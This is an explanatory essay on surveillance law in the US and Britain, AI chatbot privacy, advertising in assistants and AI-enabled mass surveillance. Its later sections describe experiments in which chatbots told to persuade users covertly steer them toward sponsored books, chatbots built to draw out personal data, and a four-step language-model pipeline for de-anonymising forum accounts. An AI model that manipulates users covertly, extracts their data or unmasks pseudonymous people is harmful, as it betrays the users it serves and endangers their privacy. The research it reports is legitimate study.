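In March 2023 the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, told the Senate that the bureau was not currently buying location data derived from internet advertising, although it had once done so for a pilot project. On 18 March 2026 his successor, Kash Patel, confirmed to the Senate Intelligence Committee that the FBI buys such data. He called the purchases lawful and said they had produced "valuable intelligence" (Washington Times, 2026). Both statements may be true, if the FBI started buying again after 2023. Uren (2026), in *FBI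 Says Why Get a Warrant When You Have Kash*, wrote that the risk of abuse had been theoretical and now felt more immediate, though the official who tracked his colleagues had already shown that the risk was real.

### From bank records to phone locations

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures", so American courts first ask whether the police carried out a search. A search usually requires a warrant, which a judge may issue only if there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime and the warrant describes what the police may look for. If the police did not carry out a search, the amendment does not require them to have any reason for what they did.

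For a long time, looking at a company's records did not count as a search of its customers. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the US Supreme Court ruled that a man had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his cheques and deposit slips, because he had voluntarily given them to his bank and taken the risk that it would pass them on. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Court applied the same reasoning to the numbers a person dials. Lawyers call this reasoning the third-party doctrine. If courts applied it strictly to modern phones, hardly any of the owners' data would be protected.

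In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court refused to go that far. Police investigating robberies had obtained, without a warrant, phone company records showing which masts Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected to. The justices held by five votes to four that getting seven days or more of these records was a search. They reasoned that people carry their phones into homes and doctors' offices, and do not really choose to share the data because they cannot take part in modern life without a phone.

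In the next important case, the police did have a warrant. In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. The police had no suspect, but witnesses and camera footage suggested that he had been using a phone. They obtained a geofence warrant, which ordered Google to identify phones that had been within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. Google had the location data because more than 500 million users had turned on Location History, a feature that recorded a phone's position about every two minutes.

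Google first supplied anonymous data on 19 users. The police chose nine of them and received their movements over two hours, inside and outside the circle. They then asked for the names of three, one of whom was Okello Chatrie. In her concurring opinion, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson noted that officers had originally asked for the further data on all 19 and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. A Russian telephone company could not have objected like this, because the FSB does not have to tell the company whom it is monitoring.

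On 29 June 2026, six of the nine Supreme Court justices agreed in *Chatrie v. United States* that the police had carried out a search. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of them, considered Location History even more revealing than the records in Carpenter's case. It could place a phone within about 20 metres, while the mast records placed Carpenter's only within an area of between an eighth of a square mile and four square miles. Location History also logged a typical user 720 times a day, while the masts logged Carpenter about 101 times.

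The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count. Kagan replied that two hours can include a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally, and that the police could choose their two hours from a record of everybody's movements, which gave them "a virtual panopticon". The government also pointed out that only about a third of Google's account holders had turned the feature on. Kagan answered that Google had prompted people repeatedly, sometimes warning that their phones would not work correctly without it, and that almost everything people do on a phone requires them to switch something on.

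Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, argued that Chatrie had chosen to share his location and had taken the same risk Miller took with his bank. His best point was that the Court was treating similar records differently. Card payments can also reveal that someone sees a psychiatrist or supports a political cause, and hardly anyone can live without a bank, yet the police still don't need a warrant for bank records. He asked whether they would now need one for someone's Amazon purchases or Google searches. Kagan's opinion gives lower courts reasons to answer yes, but the Court did not decide either question.

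Police now generally need a warrant to make a company hand over phone location data, however short the period, except in emergencies. The Supreme Court left the court of appeals to decide whether the warrant in Chatrie's case was valid. Even if it wasn't, Chatrie may lose, because courts often admit evidence that police gathered while honestly relying on a faulty warrant. In July 2025, before the ruling, Google moved Location History onto users' phones, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data.

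### May the government buy what it cannot demand?

US agencies buy data that they would need a warrant to demand from the company holding it, a practice known as the data broker loophole. *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* both concerned orders to companies to hand over data, and according to Resch no court has directly decided whether buying data can be a search.

Secrecy is one reason. Chatrie's lawyers could challenge the geofence warrant because they knew about it. An agency that buys data can use it as a tip, gather evidence another way and never mention the purchase, so a defendant may have nothing to challenge. Courts can also avoid the question by admitting the evidence on other grounds. A Supreme Court ruling would also take years. Chatrie's case took seven from warrant to ruling.

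Defenders of buying data argue that the police may do what anyone else may do. The Supreme Court has allowed officers to search rubbish left at the kerb and to look into a garden from an aeroplane, because any member of the public could do the same. Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Intelligence Committee, argues that the FBI should use data that is on sale, as reported in *FBI is buying data that can be used to track people* (2026). It would be odd if a gym chain could buy a record that might help find a kidnapper and the FBI could not. The Fourth Amendment also restricts the government, not companies, and a broker that sells its records willingly has not been searched. The law professor Orin Kerr argued in 2021 that the amendment therefore leaves the government free to buy business records. ICE adds that it buys data tied to advertising identifiers, not names or phone numbers.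 This is the weakest argument for buying, because a phone's overnight location usually identifies its owner.

Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, compares buying data to police without a warrant paying a landlord $100 for a spare key. The Supreme Court has ruled that neither a landlord nor a hotel clerk can consent to a search of somebody else's room. The comparison is imperfect because a broker owns a copy of the data, while a landlord doesn't own a copy of the tenant's belongings. But Google also had its own copy of Chatrie's data and used it for advertising, and he still won on this point. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026) argue in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* that if people don't give up their privacy by using a phone normally, it makes little sense for a payment to take it away. Resch points out that, in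 practice, an agency buying data needs a budget instead of probable cause.

The argument for requiring a warrant to buy location data seems stronger after *Chatrie*. Kagan worried that officials could reconstruct anybody's movements, and they can do that just as easily with data they buy. A future court might still limit her reasoning to data that the government orders companies to hand over. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who supplied the sixth vote, would protect Location History as a user's property, partly because Google's users could edit and delete it. The woman with the weather app has never heard of the broker and has no agreement with it that gives her such control, so his approach might protect her less than it protects Chatrie.

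### Section 702 after its expiry

Section 702 is the legal basis for PRISM. Each year, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews certifications that set out what kinds of intelligence the agencies may seek and the rules for handling it. New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) reported nearly 350,000 targets. The government has never published an estimate of how many messages from Americans to these targets it collects.

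The main dispute is about later searches of those messages. FBI staff can search the collection for an American's name or email address without a warrant, which critics call the backdoor search loophole. In *FISA*, a speech to the Senate in April, Wyden (2026) said that officials had searched for Black Lives Matter protesters, campaign donors and a state judge who had complained about the police. He also said that the FBI had increased its searches for Americans by more than a third in 2025, and that searches involving politicians, journalists and other sensitive subjects had more than tripled. The overall increase came after the official count had fallen from about 57,000 in 2023 to about 5,500 in 2024. Wyden nevertheless called the programme "undeniably a useful tool" for learning about foreigners.

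Congress last renewed Section 702 in 2024, for two years. In April 2026, extensions of five years and 18 months failed because of Republican defections. The House then approved a three-year extension by 235 votes to 191, but the Senate did not pass it. Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026) describes the short extension that followed. The senators wanted the public to see a classified opinion of 17 March in which, according to Wyden, the surveillance court had found major compliance problems. President Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a housing finance official loyal to him, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily, and renewal lost much of its Democratic support. Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026.

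Collection has continued anyway because the surveillance court had approved new certifications in March, and the law lets the agencies use them until they expire on 17 March 2027. Companies must still hand over data until then, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). In November the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the head of the CIA asked Congress to restore the law.

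Its supporters hoped to do this in the lame-duck session, between the November election and the arrival of the new Congress in January. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reports a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wanted to finish before January because he expected the new Congress to pass "a very different 702". Wyden opposed any renewal in that session without major reforms, and told Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, that he had never felt so close to real reform. On 18 November negotiators had still not settled whether the defence bill would include Section 702, and an account published on 4 December reported no agreement since. The existing orders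 last until March, so the new Congress would have about ten weeks to act before collection had to stop.

### The Government Surveillance Reform Act

Wyden and the Republican senator Mike Lee introduced the Government Surveillance Reform Act in 2026, and members of the House have a similar bill. The Senate bill would address both disputes by requiring warrants. Federal agencies would need one to deliberately read an American's emails or texts, whether collected under FISA or in another way, and to buy Americans' personal information from data brokers.

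In April 2024 a House amendment to require a warrant for searches of Section 702 data failed on a 212 to 212 tie. The same month the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act by 219 votes to 199. The act would have closed the data broker loophole, but the Senate never voted on it.

Intelligence officials object that warrants would take too long and that many searches protect the people concerned, for example when a foreign hacker has attacked an American company. Exceptions for emergencies and for people who consent would answer much of this objection. It is harder to answer the objection that, under the ban on purchases, advertisers, private detectives and foreign governments could still buy the data and only the American government would need a judge's permission. But an advertiser cannot arrest or deport anyone, which is a good reason to hold the government to a stricter rule.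 Wyden also fears that AI will make bought data far more revealing, an issue that arose in the AI company Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

### Britain's rules on bulk datasets

British law focuses more on what data an intelligence agency holds than on how the agency got it. A bulk personal dataset is a collection of information about many people, most of whom are of no interest to the agency. It might be a passport register or a file bought from a company. A parliamentary committee first revealed in March 2015 that MI5, MI6 and GCHQ held such datasets.

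Under the UK's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, an intelligence agency needs a warrant to keep or examine a bulk personal dataset. A minister issues the warrant, and a senior judge must approve it. Unlike the NSA or the FBI, an agency that bought the weather app's records would therefore need permission to use them. This closes much of the loophole for the intelligence agencies, but the rules do not cover the police.

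The permission is also much broader than an American warrant. It covers a whole dataset, so the agency does not have to show that any particular person in it has done anything suspicious. In 2024 Parliament made the process less strict for datasets in which people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy, a category whose limits depend heavily on the agencies' own judgement. The safeguards have not always been followed either. In 2023 a tribunal found that MI5 had held some people's data unlawfully for years because it had not followed the rules on storing and deleting it.

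## What do AI assistants learn about their users, and who uses it?

Bank records and phone locations show what people have done. Conversations with AI assistants also show what people worry about and what they are thinking of doing.

A language model learns to read, summarise and write text mainly by predicting the next word in a very large collection of writing. A chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, passes a user's message to a language model and displays the reply.

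The model does not remember earlier messages by itself, so the chatbot sends it the conversation so far with each new message, along with the company's instructions. The company usually stores the conversation under the user's account, together with any files, photos or voice recordings. Many chatbots also have a memory that lasts across conversations. Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Conversations*, distinguish saved memories, which the user asks the chatbot to keep, from reference memories, which the software infers from past chats.

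Some assistants also work as agents, carrying out tasks for the user. If the man with the sore knee asks an agent to book a physiotherapist, it may read his calendar and email, visit several clinics' websites and pay a deposit. One company can then have a log of activity that his email provider, browser and bank used to record separately.

### One search and one conversation

The man's search about his sore knee gave Google four words and a few clicks to record. Suppose he asks a chatbot about the knee. A useful answer depends on the details, so he explains that he is 47, that the knee hurts on stairs and that he had an operation on it ten years ago. He has entered a marathon in April. He drives a delivery van and would lose pay if he rested. When the chatbot asks about medicines, he names one he takes for depression. Finally, he asks whether he has to tell his employer.

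Google could have guessed some of this from years of his searches, but he told the assistant in ten minutes and gave his reasons. A shoe shop would pay to know about the marathon, an insurer would want to know about the operation, and his employer would be interested in the last question. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, makes a similar point to advertisers in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), which says that users explain "what matters to them, and the constraints they face".

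Chats can mislead too, since people ask on behalf of friends or make things up for a story. But most people have little reason to lie to a chatbot when they want its advice.

### What leaves the page

Jazlan and colleagues opened new accounts on 20 popular chatbot websites and typed "pregnancy test near me" into each. They recorded everything the browser sent and searched it for the prompt, the reply, and the test user's name and email address, including hashed versions.

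Seventeen of the 20 sites sent information to at least one outside company. Fifteen sent the chat's web address or identifying number to advertising, analytics or social media companies. The address or number doesn't by itself reveal what the person wrote, but the recipient can use it to tell when other data comes from the same conversation. On some sites, anyone with the address may be able to open the chat.

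Three smaller services, Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, sent readable text from both the user's question and the assistant's answer to Microsoft Clarity. Clarity is a session replay service, which lets a website's developers watch a reconstruction of what a visitor saw. All three services' privacy policies name some outside companies but not Clarity. SeaArt's page also contacted 13 advertising companies in a single session.

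Better-known services also exposed user data, but less of it. Claude and Mistral sent the tester's name and email address to Intercom, which runs their customer support windows, even though the tester never opened one. Perplexity sent a hashed email address to a marketing analytics firm. Character.AI sent the unhashed address to two firms that help developers monitor and test their software.

Gemini, Meta AI and Duck.ai contacted no outside company. This gives users of Gemini and Meta AI little protection, because Google and Meta run the largest advertising businesses themselves. Duck.ai, from the search company DuckDuckGo, protects users more because it removes their internet address before passing a question to the companies whose models answer it.

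The study used one prompt on each website and did not cover phone apps. It could not detect data that companies exchange directly between their servers, so the real amount of sharing may be higher. It also did not examine what outside companies did with the data they received. The most useful finding for users is that, in the private modes offered by seven of the services, Jazlan and colleagues found neither the conversation nor the user's identity going to any outsider.

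Chats can also leak through other software on the same computer. In December 2025 the security firm Koi reported that Urban VPN, a free browser extension, was copying users' conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots for a data broker. A government agency could then buy these records from the broker, as agencies already do with phone location data.

### Training, human readers and the police

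AI companies use conversations to train new models. OpenAI's American privacy policy of September 2026 allows the company to train on prompts, files, images and recordings unless the user opts out, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. Under the same policy, OpenAI also holds information about people who have never used ChatGPT, because it keeps the address books of users who connect their contacts. Anthropic, which makes Claude, changed its rules in 2025 so that it keeps chats for up to five years if the user allows training, and for 30 days otherwise. Google has told Gemini users that human reviewers read some conversations to improve the service.

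Training on the man's medical history makes tiny adjustments to billions of numbers rather than storing a record that someone could look up. Most conversations leave no recoverable trace in the model. But language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training text, and opting out later does not remove what a finished model has already learned.

Governments can ask for the stored chats. Under a policy in force since January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gives them user data only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. Amazon relied on a similar emergency exception when it gave police recordings from Ring doorbells. *Chatrie* did not settle whether the Fourth Amendment protects stored chats, but Justice Kagan's reasoning about sensitive data that people cannot easily avoid creating seems to apply.

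Courts can also order AI companies to keep and hand over chats in private lawsuits. In May 2025, a judge in the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted themselves. The order lasted until September. The court later required OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed, from users who had nothing to do with the dispute.

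### Advertising in assistants

Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with Meta AI to choose the advertisements and posts they see on Facebook and Instagram. The change took effect on 16 December, according to Proton's *Meta is using private AI chats for ads* (2025). Someone who chats about hiking may see advertisements for boots. Meta excludes topics it lists as sensitive, such as health, religion and politics, and does not use chats this way in the European Union, Britain or South Korea. Users elsewhere cannot turn this off, according to Zoltan's *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?* (2026). The man's knee is a health topic and his marathon is a hobby, so Meta's software has to classify a sentence that mentions both.

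OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. Adults on the Free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan see them in a labelled box below the answer. To choose them, OpenAI uses the current conversation, the user's general location and their language. Where it offers personalised advertisements, they are on by default and can also draw on past chats, memory and the user's reactions to earlier advertisements. In the European Union and Switzerland, it uses only the current chat.

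OpenAI does not place advertisements beside conversations about personal health, mental health or politics. This rule covers where advertisements appear, but OpenAI's FAQ, *Ads in ChatGPT*, does not explain whether a conversation about a man's knee could affect which shoes ChatGPT advertises to him a week later.

Advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of views and clicks, and OpenAI promises never to give them conversations. But *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that shops can share data with OpenAI by putting its tracking code on their pages and by sending sales records through companies such as LiveRamp. Zoltan, who runs a privacy website, reports that its test of American telehealth sites found that the code sent OpenAI the full web address of a page about erectile dysfunction. According to PPC Land, OpenAI's policy of 30 April 2026 also allows it to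 share user information with marketing partners so that they can target advertisements elsewhere. A spokesperson said this could include cookie or device numbers but not conversations.

*OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that OpenAI uses a language model to work out what the person wants from several messages and to run the auction. The auction for the newspaper page looked up a cookie instead. OpenAI's ranking depends on relevance to the conversation as well as on the bid. As in Meta's auction, no outside bidder needs to receive the man's data, but OpenAI has to read the conversation to run the auction.

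At launch, OpenAI charged advertisers $60 per thousand views and required them to spend at least $200,000, according to PPC Land. That is six cents a view, about 50 times the price Marotta and colleagues found for magazine advertisements with a cookie in 2016. A launch price mostly reflects what curious large advertisers will pay, and is poor evidence that the advertisements increase sales. By the end of August, OpenAI was earning advertising revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. That is less than a dollar for each of its more than one billion weekly users, compared with about $56 for each of Meta's daily users.

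Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, surveyed the official rules of the main assistants in May. They found that companies were cautious, labelling advertisements and keeping them separate from the answer. Microsoft went a little further with an "ad voice" in Copilot that explains how the advertisement relates to the conversation.

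The business has grown quickly since then. By 21 October, ChatGPT's advertisements were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Google has extended advertisements in AI Mode, its conversational search engine, to ten more countries, and in the United States it now also shows them when users ask follow-up questions (Sood, 2026, *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*).

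*Google Privacy Update Lets Connected Apps Shape AI Mode Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reported that Google also changed its privacy policy in October so that information from a user's Gmail, Photos and Drive can shape advertisements in AI Mode if the user has connected them. People connect their email to get better answers, but Google can now also use it to personalise advertisements, although it promised in 2017 to stop scanning Gmail for that purpose.

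| Assistant | Advertisements in early December 2026 | What can shape them |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Below answers on the Free and Go plans | Current chat and location; past chats and memory if personalised |
| Microsoft Copilot | In the chat, for signed-in users without Microsoft 365 | Current chat; chat history and other Microsoft data if personalised |
| Google's AI search | Around AI answers, and inside them in some countries | The search; the user's Google advertising profile and connected apps if personalised |
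| Meta AI | None in the chat, but on Facebook and Instagram | Chats, except on listed sensitive topics |
| Gemini app | None | |
| Claude | None | |

The two empty cells may later be filled. *Google planea anuncios en Gemini con datos de chats* (Dergarabedian, 2026) reports that Google plans to put advertisements in Gemini that draw on chats. In February 2026 Anthropic promised that Claude would have no sponsored links or paid product placements and that advertisers would not influence its answers, but a company can drop such a promise whenever it wants. In 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called advertising a "last resort", and OpenAI introduced it less than two years later.

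### Can a chatbot steer its users?

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how far a chatbot can change what people choose. They asked 2,012 people who often read e-books to choose one from a real Kindle catalogue to receive afterwards. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20 per cent of the time.

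Participants used either an ordinary search page or a chatbot built on one of five leading language models. Afterwards the researchers asked whether anything had seemed biased and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The last column shows the share of correct answers, counting people who noticed nothing as zero.

| What people used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
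|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The conversation alone made little difference, and the small gap between the first two rows could easily be chance. The increase came from the instruction to persuade. If everyone who would have chosen a sponsored book anyway still did so, the chatbot told to persuade changed the choices of about half of the others. The increase of 38.8 percentage points is roughly 100 times the effect of Facebook's voting message. The five models did not differ significantly.

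Labels helped people spot the promoted books but did not clearly protect people from being persuaded. The fall from 61.2 to 55.5 per cent was not statistically significant, although a larger study might confirm a modest benefit. Only 22.3 per cent of people who used the persuasive chatbot without labels reported any bias, and those who did were usually right about which books it had favoured.

Doctorow's objection that advertisers mostly find people who are already interested does not apply here, because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random. However, the choice of a free novel is easy to influence. Nobody lost money, and the sponsored books were no worse than the rest. When the researchers offered a dollar in place of the book, a similar share of every group, between 30 and 39 per cent, kept the book. After people learned about the sponsorship, the share taking the dollar rose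 by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups and about 1 point in the search group. The result shows that a chatbot can redirect a choice between similar products, but it is much weaker evidence that one could sell somebody a car or change their vote.

No major company admits to giving its assistant such instructions. OpenAI says that its advertisements run on separate systems and do not affect the answers, but outsiders have no way to check. Qiu and Mei explain why this is difficult. They define commercial influence as a difference:

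influence = chance of choosing a product when someone has interfered with the answer − chance when nobody has

The researchers could measure both chances because they controlled the chatbot. The man with the sore knee sees only one answer and cannot compare it with the one he would have received if nobody had paid.

Qiu and Mei also argue that naming a product is the easiest kind of influence to detect. If the chatbot recommends a particular knee brace, a label can disclose that. The chatbot could also describe the pain as something to treat with equipment rather than rest, without mentioning a brand. An agent could book the physiotherapist who pays a commission. Over several months, an assistant could lead the man to think that every run requires a purchase. It is not obvious where a "Sponsored" label would go in the last three cases, and there is still little research on them.

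### Do human-like chatbots serve surveillance capitalism?

In *Simulated Affection, Engineered Trust*, Olof-Ors and Smit (2025) apply Zuboff's theory to the way chatbots imitate people. They argue that users confide more in a chatbot that feels like a friend, which gives companies better data, and that users who come to depend on it return more often and share more. A friendly character also makes it easier to forget the company behind it, and users who become attached to that character may oppose rules that would change it. Their main example is Replika, an app that offers artificial friends and partners. When the company removed the app's erotic features in 2023, some users grieved and compared the change to a lobotomy.

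The claim about confiding has the best support. In a randomised trial with 502 people, Xiao Zhan and colleagues (2025) found that chatbots instructed to collect personal information obtained more of it than ordinary ones. The most effective versions used the social side of conversation, and users did not find them especially risky. The evidence on dependence is weaker. Heavy chatbot users report more loneliness, but this may be because lonely people use chatbots more.

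Replika fits the theory less well than it first appears. It earns money mainly from subscriptions, so it can profit from its users' attachment without selling predictions to advertisers. Its users also knew whom to blame, and after they protested, the company restored the features for existing customers. Olof-Ors and Smit treat chatbots' human manner as a deliberate strategy, but they also cite research showing that some of it comes from training models on human conversation. They acknowledge a lack of research on how chatbots affect thinking. The book experiment does not isolate the effect of a human manner, because it compared a chatbot with a search page rather than a warm chatbot with a plain one.

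A better example is Meta AI, where what a user confides to a friendly character can help determine which ads they see. In such cases, their proposal to ban companies from using messages for targeted advertising addresses the incentive directly. Making the chatbot sound more like a machine would leave the incentive in place and take something away from people who like talking to it.

### Would subscriptions, local processing or short retention help?

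Defenders of AI companies say the advertising model is not inevitable, because users can pay instead. ChatGPT's Plus plan costs $20 a month, or $240 a year, which is more than 240 times what OpenAI was earning in advertising per weekly user in August, so the company has good reason not to annoy subscribers. Plus subscribers see no advertisements, and Free users can opt out of them by accepting fewer messages and features.

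But paying removes only one use of the data. The company may still train on subscribers' chats unless they opt out, and a court can still order it to hand the chats over. Go subscribers pay $96 a year and still see advertisements. Most users do not pay, and those who cannot afford to must accept the advertisements. This is close to Morozov's worry about companies selling privacy to the rich.

If the language model runs on the user's own phone and the conversation never leaves it, the company can't train on the conversation, show it to an advertiser's software or give it to a court. Police who unlock the phone could still read it, and so could spyware such as Pegasus. Phones can run only fairly small models, so an assistant may send harder questions to a server. An agent that books a medical appointment also has to give the clinic the patient's name.

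Quick deletion of chats limits what a hacker, a court or a new owner of the company can obtain later. It does not prevent advertising based on the current conversation, which is how ChatGPT's advertisements already work in the European Union. Outside companies such as Clarity keep copies for as long as their own rules allow. The New York Times case also showed that a judge can order a company to keep chats it had promised to delete.

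None of the three measures stops an assistant from favouring a product. A chatbot that ran entirely on the man's phone and kept no record of his conversations could still recommend the knee brace whose maker had paid the developer. Somebody outside the company would have to test the assistant's answers with and without the payment to detect this.

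## What changes when AI can analyse everyone's data?

Secret police forces, including Orwell's, have always been able to collect far more than their officers had time to read or listen to. A language model can now do much of the reading, cheaply enough to change whom a government can afford to watch.

### What it costs to read everything

At the Stasi's ratio of one officer to 180 people, the United States, with some 330 million people, would need about 1.8 million officers. If each cost $50,000 a year, together they would cost about $92 billion a year.

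Companies charge for language models by the token, a piece of text about three-quarters of a word long. Suppose a government collected 10,000 tokens of text a day about each person, or roughly 7,500 words of messages, searches, purchases and places visited. For 330 million people, that comes to 3.3 trillion tokens a day. In 2025 Google charged $0.10 per million tokens of input for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of its cheapest models, and OpenAI charged half as much for GPT-5 nano. Prices change often and better models cost more, so the table shows the daily cost at several prices.

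| Price per million tokens | Cost per day | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | $165,000 | $60 million |
| $0.10 | $330,000 | $120 million |
| $1 | $3.3 million | $1.2 billion |
| $5 | $16.5 million | $6 billion |

Even the cost in the last row is about a fifteenth of the cost of the officers. Oceania would pay less still, because it mainly watches its 45 million Party members. If each said 15,000 words a day within range of a telescreen, a model that costs $0.10 per million tokens could read the transcripts for $90,000 a day, replacing millions of human watchers.

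The sum assumes that the government already has the data, but most of it belongs to companies that the government would have to pay or compel. It also leaves out the cost of turning speech into text and the model's mistakes. The largest omission is the work of following up. If the model picked out one person in a thousand each day, officers would have 330,000 cases a day to look into. At an hour each, that would take about 41,000 people working eight-hour days. A government would still need a large police force, but its officers could spend their time on the people the model had selected.

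Stored data also becomes more useful. A Stasi officer who had read a thousand letters for signs of an escape plan would have had to reread them all to find out which writers went to church. A model could do the second search about as easily as the first, and a new government could use one to search records that an earlier government had gathered for another purpose.

### Working out what people have not said

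Attribute inference means working out facts a person has not stated, such as income or home town, from other data about them. To predict personality and politics from Facebook Likes, researchers first had to train a statistical model on thousands of volunteers' answers. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) found that general-purpose language models could make similar inferences from ordinary writing without such training.

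Researchers gave language models comments by real Reddit users and asked for each writer's location, income, sex and other details. In one example, a writer complains about waiting at a junction to make a "hook turn", an unusual manoeuvre associated with Melbourne. The best model's first guess was right up to 85 per cent of the time, and one of its first three guesses was right up to 95 per cent of the time. The work cost about a hundredth as much as using human investigators and took a 240th of the time. Running the comments through anonymisation software first did not stop the models from inferring personal details.

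People had worked out the "correct" answers by reading the profiles. The study therefore shows that a model could match a careful human reader at much lower cost, but not whether the model found things that no human would. Models have improved considerably since 2023, so the accuracy figures are mainly of historical interest.

### Putting names to anonymous accounts

De-anonymisation means linking supposedly anonymous data to a named person. In 2008, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov did this by comparing anonymous Netflix ratings with public reviews on IMDb. A handful of films could be enough to identify somebody. Their method needed structured data. An investigator could do something similar with forum posts, but might spend hours on each account, so most people who wrote under a pseudonym were safe unless somebody was determined to find them.

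Lermen, Swanson and colleagues automated the investigator's work in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026). To be able to check their results, they chose 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had revealed their identities by linking to their own LinkedIn pages. A language model removed names, links and other direct identifiers from a summary of each person's posts. An AI agent then searched the web for the person described.

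The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for almost all the others. It found 67 per cent of the people it could have found (its recall), and 90 per cent of its answers were right (its precision). Each search cost between $1 and $4, so the $7 million that NSO charged for a standard Pegasus licence would pay for at least 1.75 million searches.

The researchers also tried the agent on interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. Of 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, the agent gave names for 11. The researchers judged nine of the names correct, but had no official list to check them against.

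For larger searches they built a system with four steps:

1. A language model condenses each account's posts into a profile of the writer.
2. Software converts the profiles into lists of numbers and finds the candidates whose numbers are most similar.
3. A stronger model compares the closest candidates and chooses one, or none.
4. The system estimates how confident it is and gives no answer below a chosen level.

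Researchers used AI to try to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. At a confidence level where 99 per cent of its answers were right, it found 45.1 per cent of the accounts, compared with 0.1 per cent for a version of the Netflix method.

Other people were much harder to find. In a second test, the system had to match Reddit users' comments in one film forum to the same users' comments in others, using only their opinions of films. When 99 per cent of its matches had to be correct, it identified 2.8 per cent of the users. When 90 per cent had to be correct, it identified 3.1 per cent of those who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more. People who reveal more details under a pseudonym are therefore easier to identify.

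Someone who links an account to a LinkedIn page is not trying to hide, and a whistleblower would probably reveal less. Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall figures may therefore be too high, but they argue that the system would make no more wrong guesses about other people. The evidence for this is weaker when very few of the accounts can be matched to anyone.

### False alarms

Security services often look for a few people among millions. Suppose that 3,300 of America's 330 million people, or one in 100,000, are plotting a political murder, and that a model analyses everyone's messages and flags 90 per cent of the plotters and 1 per cent of everyone else.

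| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plotters | 2,970 | 330 |
| Everyone else | 3.3 million | 326.7 million |

About one flagged person in 1,100 is a plotter. If an officer spent one working day on each case, checking them all would take 15,000 officers a full year. If the error rate were cut to one in 10,000, about one flagged person in 12 would be a plotter. That might be worth an investigator's time, but 33,000 innocent people would still be investigated.

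The same arithmetic casts doubt on the boldest claim in the de-anonymisation study. Lermen and colleagues estimate that their method could find at least 9 per cent of identifiable users at 90 per cent precision, even if only one account in 10,000 had a match. In a million searches, 100 accounts would have a match and the system would find nine. For 90 per cent of its answers to be right, it could name only one wrong person in all the other searches. But the researchers tested it on 5,000 accounts that had no match, far too few to measure an error rate of one in a million. Even if it made no mistakes on those 5,000, the true rate could plausibly be as high as six in 10,000, which would produce about 600 wrong names along with the nine right ones.

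False alarms matter much less when the target group is large. Suppose the government wants a list of its critics, who make up 30 per cent of the population, and the model has the same error rates as in the first example. It would flag 89 million critics and 2.3 million other people, so more than 97 per cent of the names on the list would be correct. Governments usually justify mass surveillance as a way to find terrorists, but a model like this would be much better at sorting the population by political opinion.

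Governments also differ in how much a mistake harms them. Police who need to convince a court have a reason to check a model's answers. If a model named the wrong person, the Party would lose little more than the arresting officers' time.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the US Defense Department and Anthropic quarrelled publicly over what a government may do with such a model. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the department worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's policy for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

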